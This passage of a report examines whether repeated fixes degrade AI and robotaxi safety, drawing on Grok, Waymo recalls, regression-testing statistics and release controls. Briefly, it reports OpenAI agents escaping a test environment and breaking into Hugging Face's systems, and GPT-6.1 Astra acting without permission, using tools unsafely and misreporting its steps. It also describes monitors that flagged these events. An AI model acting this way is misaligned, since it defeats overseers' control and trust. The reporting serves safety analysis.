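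Of all Grok's failures, this one looks most like harm from accumulated patches, because lines left over from an earlier configuration caused problems in a later one. It would count as such only if the old lines were written as fixes, and xAI has not explained why it wrote them.

### Grok after July 2025

In a statement reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, xAI says that it responded by deleting the old code and restructuring the whole system around Grok. Within days, the newly released Grok 4 had another problem. When asked for its opinion, the model would infer that it ought to agree with its owner and search X for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt again.

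Grok 4 also sometimes gave its surname as Hitler. xAI explained that the model, having no surname, searched the web for one and found jokes about the MechaHitler episode. The earlier incident therefore helped cause the later one through the web, not through a patch. Anyone who only counted successive incidents would wrongly take this as evidence that the July repair had done damage.

In January 2026, users were getting Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, but this was a narrow fix because the separate Grok app still produced such images. Days later, the company announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested it later that month still obtained sexualised images, even after telling Grok that the people shown had not consented.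 The later block either failed or missed some cases, and outsiders could not tell which without seeing the filter.

Several of xAI's fixes to Grok were too narrow, but none has been shown to have caused the next incident. The faults were in different configuration items, including the prompt, the surrounding code, the model's use of search and the image filters. This looks more like generally weak configuration control than a steady loss of safety with each patch, although xAI has published too little to rule out such a loss.

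### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's record is much more detailed because its cars are subject to recall law. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recalled car doesn't have to go to a garage, and the report often describes a change Waymo has already made.

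Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' next actions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the road.

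The feature had not caused this fault before the new release, so the fault is a regression caused by an interaction, like several of those at Anthropic. Whether it is evidence against patching depends on why Waymo made the changes. If the company added the feature after complaints about cars blocking buses, an old patch and a new release together created a hazard for children. In the filing, Waymo gives no reason for either change.

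Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October, and sent a hotfix to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The update also made other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, so even Waymo might have struggled to tell which change had which effect.

Violations continued. Austin ISD, the school district of Austin, Texas, complained of five that took place after Waymo assured it in a letter on 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the hotfix, because the rollout ran until 17 November and some of the cars may not have received it yet. The evidence from after that date is better. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation in Austin by 1 December. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally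 pass school buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes one more on 25 March.

It is hard to tell from the Austin figures whether the hotfix helped. The district counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and late November, about 1.4 a week. It counted five more in the next eight weeks, but about three of those weeks were holidays, so the later rate was around one per school week. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. In November 2026 Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. That is more encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the company may have made further changes by then.

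### Why the buses fix was too narrow

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. The software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

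The January incident would have happened even if the hotfix had worked perfectly. The hotfix changed how the software weighed waiting for a bus against clearing its path, but in January a person gave the wrong answer. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, complains of at least two failed attempts at a fix. For the January case, "too narrow" is a better description than "failed", though the hotfix still did not make the children at the bus stop any safer.

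Waymo's diagnosis appears to have been narrow from the start. The company linked only 12 citations to the behaviour it recalled, but schools in Austin and Atlanta had together reported about 26 violations by early December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count began in May 2025, months before the August release, so some of its cases may have had another cause. Waymo also gave a different explanation for the Atlanta case that started the federal investigation. The car approached from an angle where the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, according to the company, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

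The hotfix might also have caused a new fault. If it made cars more hesitant around school buses, they may have sent more questions to remote assistants, giving the assistants more chances to answer wrongly. No public evidence shows that this happened, but comparing the number of such questions per bus encounter before and after 17 November would show whether it did.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

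The hotfix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the August release was in wide use for only about two months before the hotfix and almost a year has passed since. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 40 in the next 12. Two thirds would have come after the hotfix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to about 3. The real numbers would show whether this happened, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found that the total is hidden in the public version of NHTSA's document.

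### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a longer series of incidents in construction zones. The first six happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned roadworks on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Either the software had not recognised the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard.

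The April measures were too narrow. They helped the cars handle the kind of closure seen in Phoenix, but a car that misreads cones needs to recognise a closure when it reaches one.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May, and in June it installed a wider set of changes. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway service resumed from 25 June.

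The incidents resumed in October. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of a later recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, lists eight cars that entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, but three days later three more cars drove into a coned-off work area. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that one incident came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

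On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers the closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy yet, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The other concerns a crash in May. A Waymo car stopped at the hand signal of a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The software stopped following the signal, so the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed that repair on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

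Ramp signs, cones and patrol cars are all ways of closing a road. Chang and colleagues argue for repairing whole groups of failures, which here would mean treating all three as one weakness. The failure of the April measures fits that argument well. But the June update was meant as a broad repair, and cars were entering closed lanes again little more than three months after freeway service resumed. Either the update covered fewer situations than Waymo thought, or it did not work reliably in the ones it covered. The descriptions of the autumn incidents are too brief to show which.

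### Which fixes caused new faults

Waymo also restricted driving near floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected water across a 40 mph road, slowed and drove in. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The change left the underlying fault in place while engineers worked on a final remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in parts of the South in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

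| Fix | What happened next | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus hotfix, November 2025 | Cars passed school buses until at least March 2026 | Too narrow in the January case; unclear in the others |
| Flood restrictions, April 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May | Probably too narrow |
| Freeway closure measures, April 2026 | Seven cars entered coned-off lanes on 18 May | Too narrow |
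| Construction-zone software, June 2026 | Eight cars entered closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November | Failed or too narrow |
| Freeway restrictions, 6 November 2026 | Three more cars did so on 9 November | Too narrow or ineffective |

No fix in the table demonstrably caused a new fault. The filings list the software versions each recall covers, which helps show where the faults came from. The school-bus recall covers only versions from 20 August to early November 2025, so one release introduced that fault. The flood and construction recalls cover versions going back to March 2022. Waymo evidently regards those faults as old ones that went unnoticed because its cars had never, or only rarely, encountered the conditions that expose them. Freeway rides for the public began only in 2025, which would explain why the construction problem took so long to appear.

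Most of this chain therefore looks more like the slow discovery of existing faults than damage caused by repeated fixes. The August 2025 release is the exception, and nobody outside Waymo knows whether any part of it was a response to an incident.

The table is also biased towards failure, because a fix that works leads to no further news. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 22 reports of odd driving by Waymo cars, 17 of which involved collisions. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Recalls Over 1,200 Robotaxis Over Software Issue* (2025) reports that Waymo released software in November 2024 to stop its cars from hitting gates and chains. Waymo's later recalls concern other hazards. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists earlier recalls over poles and towed vehicles, and the fixes for all these problems may well have worked.

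### The crash record

Waymo responds to criticism of particular faults by citing its overall safety record. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim of a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

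Both figures are Waymo's own. Outsiders can check the number of crashes fairly well, because NHTSA requires companies to report them. The human benchmark is harder to check, because it depends on which roads and drivers count as comparable and on how many minor crashes people never report. Still, only a very large error in the benchmark would turn an 82% advantage into a disadvantage.

Waymo's average safety record can be excellent even if its cars repeatedly fail around school buses and roadworks. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, and Waymo had 180. The 13 cars that drove into construction zones in April and May hit nobody, so they added nothing to the 180. If each had caused an injury, the total would have been 193 and the reduction would have dropped only from 82% to 81%. Most driving consists of ordinary turns, junctions and queues, so a system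 that handles those better than people do will have a good average.

Failures that are rare per mile can still happen often in a large fleet. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it estimated in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a failure that occurs once in a million miles would happen about twice a week. NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

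The crash figure also measures the safety margin poorly. A car that passes a school bus seconds after a child has crossed the road counts the same as one that waits. The injury figure counts a bruise the same as a crippling injury.

A cumulative average would barely change if safety had declined recently. If the reduction had been 83% over the first 240 million miles and only 70% over the last 30 million, the total would still round to 82%, although the crash rate would have risen by about three quarters. There is some evidence against such a decline. In its own analysis of federal data, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even as the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled with the growth of the fleet. Part of the fall could come from the move onto freeways, which usually have fewer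 crashes per mile than city streets. Even so, if each round of patching made the system more dangerous in general, its crash rate should be rising, and nothing in the public data suggests that it is.

Waymo's chief safety officer also claimed that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, which may be true. Austin's human drivers commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, compared with a few dozen by Waymo, but there are vastly more human drivers. A fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encounters a stopped school bus. Waymo has said only that its cars do so thousands of times a week nationwide.

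### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about the causes of Grok's incidents comes from xAI. Users can save offensive answers and read the published prompts, but they can't confirm that the review step promised in May 2025 exists or that the old code is gone. The July statement gives times, which is more than many developers publish, but no version numbers or count of harmful answers. If xAI had blamed the model instead, nobody outside the company could have discovered the deprecated instructions.

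Waymo has less control over what the public learns about its incidents. School buses carry cameras, police write citations, and construction workers notice a taxi in a closed lane. Waymo's recall filings add software dates, the timing of internal decisions and a description of the remedy. NHTSA also checks the filings. When Waymo reported the flood recall without a final remedy, NHTSA told it to submit an amended report once it had one.

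Recall filings give a partial view. Waymo writes them, and files only when it or the regulator considers a fault to be a safety defect, so hundreds of uneventful changes may go unrecorded. Filings can also come months after a fix. Waymo had installed the repair for gates and chains in every car by 26 December 2024, but did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), the company now favours further discussion of how recalls should work for constantly changing software. A looser rule would save Waymo some paperwork but remove much of the evidence used here.

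NHTSA can demand far more information than the public sees. During its school-bus investigation, it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked Waymo to list every change since March 2020 that might relate to the problem, with the date, the reason, the software versions before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer. The stated reasons would show which changes were incident-driven patches, and so whether a patch helped to cause the August 2025 fault. No agency has published a comparable list for a car or a chatbot.

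## How developers test, release and retire changes

A developer that records the reason, date and version numbers of each patch when making it could answer a request like NHTSA's from its own files. Such records are hardest to keep for urgent patches, because staff want to stop the harm before documenting the patch.

Suppose one Friday afternoon the furniture shop's chatbot tells the mother of a toddler that the wall strap for a tall wardrobe is optional. The manufacturer requires the strap, because a wardrobe can topple onto a child who climbs it.

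### An urgent patch from complaint to review

Before changing anything, the developer saves the conversation, the full text that the harness sent to the model, and the version of every configuration item then running. Without these, nobody can replay the failure later. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training models recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

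Next the shop contains the harm, before it knows the cause, by sending every message about wall fixings to a member of staff. This is crude, but it doesn't require the model to do anything new, so the main risk is a longer queue. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a four-stage response plan (prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, recover and follow up) in which the developer decides beforehand which events trigger which response. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

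To find the cause, the shop replays the saved conversation 20 times on the current system and 20 times on the February baseline. Every baseline reply says the wall strap is required, while 14 of the current system's replies call it optional. The shop then removes the later patches one at a time and traces the fault to the conversation summary added in May, which had dropped the mother's opening remark about her child. An engineer in a hurry would have added a sentence about wall straps to the system prompt, and the summary would have kept dropping other important facts.

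The engineer instead changes the harness to keep any mention of children or injuries word for word. The shop tests the change on the original conversation, on reworded versions of it, and on similar but harmless questions, such as how to hang a mirror. It also reruns the tests from every earlier incident and a broad set of ordinary questions, on both of its models. A second person then approves the change. AI agents can alter safety settings, so the rules on who may change a configuration have to cover agents as well as staff.

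A staged rollout starts with 5% of conversations. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a day, 100 go to the new version. If that version has a fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations, the shop would need about 3,000 conversations, or 30 days at this level, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Staged rollouts catch common faults quickly and limit how many people a rare fault reaches, but a first week with no observed faults is weak evidence that no rare fault exists.

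During the rollout, the shop labels every conversation with its configuration version so that staff can compare complaints about the old and new versions. Finally, it decides to end Friday's rule about wall fixings once the new harness has reached everyone, and to review the harness change in three months.

### Cases that were right before and wrong after

In ordinary software, if a regression test used to pass and now fails, a change has broken something. Language models get some questions wrong in every version, so researchers count the answers that change between versions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the *negative flip rate* as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update lowers a model's score on 1,000 questions from 600 to 570, with 65 answers going from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls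 by 3 percentage points, but the negative flip rate is 6.5%.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use a different denominator, the number of cases the old model got right, which would make the rate in this example 10.8%. The six updates to open models they studied raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points, but all six produced negative flips. For example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor answered the howler monkey.

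*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains. A patch for one fault rarely raises the overall score by much, so patches may be especially prone to negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests compiling a set of critical use cases to test each update against, and a developer's past incidents are an obvious source.

Asking each question only once is a poor way to tell which cases have changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked old and new versions of two small models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference between versions exceeded the models' normal variation.

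| Update | Change in average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The losses clustered by subject. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, which a law firm choosing the newer Qwen could not have learned from its average score. The Qwen losses are less certain, because shuffling the version labels could produce as many by chance. For Llama, Cacioli also compared these results with a test that took one answer per question. That test missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were within normal variation.

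Safety tests run with a model's reasoning on can also miss faults that appear when it is off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained on correct advice even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and the damage showed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer that tests with reasoning on and later shortens or disables it to save money could therefore expose a fault that was already in the weights. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so the result does not show how often ordinary updates cause it.

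### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a patch has reduced accuracy from 60% to 57%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03²

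The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The formula gives about 4,200 independent cases per version, or 8,400 answers in all. The divisor is the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

Paraphrases of the same question are not independent cases, though counting them as such is a common shortcut. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and counted the 180 prompts as 30 independent cases. A developer who writes 42 versions of each of 100 questions has 4,200 prompts but far fewer than 4,200 independent cases.

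Giving both versions the same questions makes the test much cheaper. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which version is better, so only the disagreements count. If d is the share of cases that exactly one version gets right, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03²

| Share of cases that exactly one version gets right | Cases needed to detect a fall from 60% to 57% |
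|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 20% | 1,730 |
| 48.6% (the two versions' answers are unrelated) | 4,200 |

With 65 lost answers and 35 gained per 1,000, d is 10%, and the developer needs about 860 questions instead of 4,200. The reduction is often smaller in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. Those comparisons were between different models, and two versions that differ by one small patch would usually disagree less often.

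Several popular sample-size calculators handle only unpaired tests, and Kotawala also warns that users who apply the standard correction for pairing to their output can end up with about half the cases they need. In one example, the correction gives 515 cases when 1,028 are needed.

Even with pairing, small test sets can reliably detect only large differences. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two methods on 200 questions. On 35 of them, one method was right and the other wrong. The smallest difference this test could detect at 80% power was 8.3 points. Averaging several answers to each question helps, because randomness in a model's replies usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, such averaging can reveal differences several times smaller.

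*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended analysing paired differences, a method already familiar to statisticians. Many evaluations are still published without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), although a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the range of chance.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. An unpaired test would need nearly 20,000 cases per version to detect a rise in the shop's unsafe replies from 1.0% to 1.3%. The shop's runs of 1,000 questions are therefore too small to rule out such a rise after a patch. A stricter rule, the *non-inferiority test*, requires the developer to show that any loss is smaller than a stated margin, so a patch tested on too few cases fails instead of passing by default.

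### Ten small losses

If ten patches each reduce a model's accuracy by 0.5 points, it falls from 60% to 55%. Suppose the developer tests each version on 4,200 new questions and compares it with the previous version. The chance of detecting any given loss is about 7%, and there is a roughly even chance that all ten patches pass. Any warning would concern a single patch and would be easy to dismiss as noise.

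Comparing each version with the original baseline lets the losses add up until the test can see them.

| Comparison | True loss | Cases per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Each patch with its predecessor | 0.5 points | About 150,000 |
| Sixth patch with the baseline | 3 points | About 4,200 |
| Tenth patch with the baseline | 5 points | About 1,500 |

With 4,200 questions, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the decline by the sixth patch and more than 99% by the tenth.

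Larger tests alone would not solve the problem. A rule that allows a 1-point loss per patch would pass all ten patches, just as the shop's 0.3-point rule passed all five of its patches. Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*, because a series of drugs, each nearly as good as the last, can end with one much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update qualified if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lost no more than 5 points on the other. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

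When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures declined steadily. The decline was limited when the regulator required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

Testing only against the first version gave the worst results of the policies tested in another simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. This policy accepted versions that lost most of the progress, as long as they compared well with the first one. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance in that simulation. A developer therefore needs to compare each proposal with both a fixed baseline and the best version approved since.

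These simulations assumed that patients stayed the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual statistical guarantees can fail if patients change. Chatbot users change too, so the shop should rerun its February baseline on this month's questions instead of relying on February's score. It can do that only while its provider still offers the February model.

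### What developers have promised and what they have shown

After Claude Code's problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised to add "soak periods" for changes that might make the model less capable, in which a change stays in limited use before wider release. In May 2025, after the flattery episode, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good, and to sometimes add a trial by volunteers.

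| Control | Commitment | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on each model for every prompt change | Anthropic, April 2026 | None in its report |
| Removing prompt lines one at a time | Anthropic, April 2026 | Exposed the harm from the length limits |
| Limiting a change to the model it targets | Anthropic, April 2026 | Written guidance, no results |
| Soak periods and gradual rollouts | Anthropic, April 2026 | It already staged rollouts in 2025, when three faults got through |
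| Trial by volunteers | OpenAI, May 2025 | None in its report |
| Blocking a launch over behaviour | OpenAI, May 2025 | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |

The rule that limits changes to one model can fail because Anthropic put it in a file of instructions for its own coding agent, and models sometimes miss written instructions. A software check that rejected any prompt change without a named model would be harder to overlook.

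Anthropic tested its code reviewer with two models on the faulty change that had made Claude forgetful. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use.

OpenAI ran a similar replay after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It fed the recorded activity to its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A new case in September is better evidence, because OpenAI's engineers already knew about the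 July incident when they built the system. In September, monitoring didn't prevent a model in training from reaching the internet through a network misconfiguration, but it flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI used one form of staged release for GPT-6 Astra, offering it first to a limited set of organisations and planning to extend it to paying users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days give a developer enough time to notice that a model flatters everyone, but probably not to notice a fault that affects one user in 100,000.

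Customers who rent a model can protect themselves by requesting a fixed version, if the provider offers one, instead of a general name that the provider can reassign to a different model. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A fixed version would guard against a change of weights until the provider retires it, but the provider could still change the servers or the sampling code, where Anthropic's faults of August 2025 arose.

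Rollback is another area where practice differs from advice. AWS tells its customers to automate rollback, test it regularly and complete it within minutes. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Restoring a prompt is much quicker than restoring a model that serves hundreds of millions of people.

Sheng and Lu tried a partial rollback, which sent the 10% of requests most likely to go wrong back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain. The score rose by 1.8 points on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but also got some answers wrong that the new model had gotten right.

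There is little evidence on which controls reduce failures in deployed products. Most of it comes from simulations, replays of known incidents and small experiments. None of the work described here compares failure rates at developers that use a given control with rates at those that don't. Low adoption may be a bigger problem than the choice of control, at least among small developers. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun prompt changes from open-source projects and found that few of those projects had usable tests.

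### When waiting does more harm than a bad patch

Thorough testing takes time, and a fault may harm users in the meantime. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day and a fault harms the user in one of every 100,000, or ten people a day. During five days of testing, the fault would harm 50 people. A patch released immediately might have a one-in-five chance of introducing an equally common fault that takes ten days to find. It would harm 20 people on average, so releasing it immediately would be better. If the new fault were five times as common, the average would be 100, and testing first would be better.

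Nobody knows these numbers at the time, so there is good reason to keep containment separate from repair. If the developer can switch off the affected feature within an hour, it can spend the five days testing without leaving users exposed. OpenAI's temporary prompt change before the GPT-4o rollback served a similar purpose. Containment can also harm people who depend on the feature. A health chatbot that stops answering questions about overdoses may fail someone who needs an answer within ten minutes.

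The controls also cost money. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. These delays can also hold up safety work, which OpenAI prioritized when it moved projects into its new, more secure environments.

### Removing and absorbing patches

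AWS gives each prompt a life cycle of draft, review, active and archived. Archiving needs a deadline, because a patch that works attracts no attention. A team that adds three patches a month and never reviews them will have 72 after two years. If it reviews each patch after six months, no more than about 18 will be awaiting a first review at any time.

At the review, the developer runs the current system with and without the patch on the tests from the original incident. A patch for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will seem to do nothing on a general test of 1,000 ordinary questions, and an engineer tidying up the prompt would delete it. If the model now passes the incident tests without the patch, the developer can remove it but should keep the tests in case the fault returns. The removal needs its own staged rollout because the patch may be masking another fault, as Anthropic's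 compiler workaround did.

The shop also has to decide what happens to a patch if nobody reviews it. Automatic deletion would suit a patch that shortens replies, but it would be reckless for the wardrobe fix, which should stay in force while the system reminds the fix's owner to review it.

Developers that train their own models can replace patches in the prompt by adding the incidents behind them to the training data. This shortens the prompt, and the model may learn to handle related cases that the written rule didn't cover. To limit forgetting, the developer can retrain from an earlier baseline or use replay.

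Absorbing a patch into a model's weights also makes it harder to inspect and remove. Anyone with access can read a sentence in a system prompt, test its effect and delete it in a minute, but nobody can find or separately remove the same correction once training has spread it across billions of weights. A developer should therefore record which patches each new model is supposed to have absorbed, and run the tests for those patches on the new model before deleting them from the prompt.

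### GPT-6.1 Astra

Sometimes the right decision is to release nothing. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. But it was worse at staying within the limits of what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to Mother Jones, it was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken.

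ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. That fits Rasmussen's account of competing pressures, except that OpenAI measured the movement towards the safety boundary before release and did not release the model. None of these reports gives test scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the regression was or how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard. The reports also don't establish whether complaints about laziness prompted the change, and the model may have been an ordinary planned upgrade.

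The decision is still the best public evidence that OpenAI acts on its 2025 commitment to block launches over behaviour. OpenAI had let good user figures outweigh testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but it shelved the new model over poor results on honesty and scope, despite gains in finishing tasks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that the decision came as AI companies faced growing scrutiny over their models' behaviour in tests, so it may not show what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that models must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public, and that its stricter requirements slow releases.

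Withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent incidents during internal testing. ITPro points out that most of OpenAI's recent incidents with runaway agents happened in its own internal evaluations, and that the company didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the regression while it continues to refine the underlying model. If it doesn't find the cause, a later version built on the same model could inherit the fault. Comparing that version only with GPT-6.1 Astra would show no regression, so OpenAI would have to compare it with GPT-6 Astra or an earlier baseline.

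## Regulation and audit of accumulated changes

Whether a changed system needs a new official review depends largely on which earlier version the developer must compare it with. If each patch is compared only with the previous version, a developer can transform a system without any single change looking important. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem in its guidance on medical software, while the European Union's AI Act leaves it mostly unresolved. Neither regime requires a company to get official approval before patching an ordinary chatbot.

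### Software changes in US medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After clearance, federal regulation requires the manufacturer to apply again before selling a modified version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in what the device is for. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this regulation to software.

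The FDA treats a software change as a design change even if the manufacturer calls it a "hot fix", "patch" or "tweak". Manufacturers have to review, approve and document every change, even one that doesn't need a new clearance. They work through a series of questions to decide whether a change needs one.

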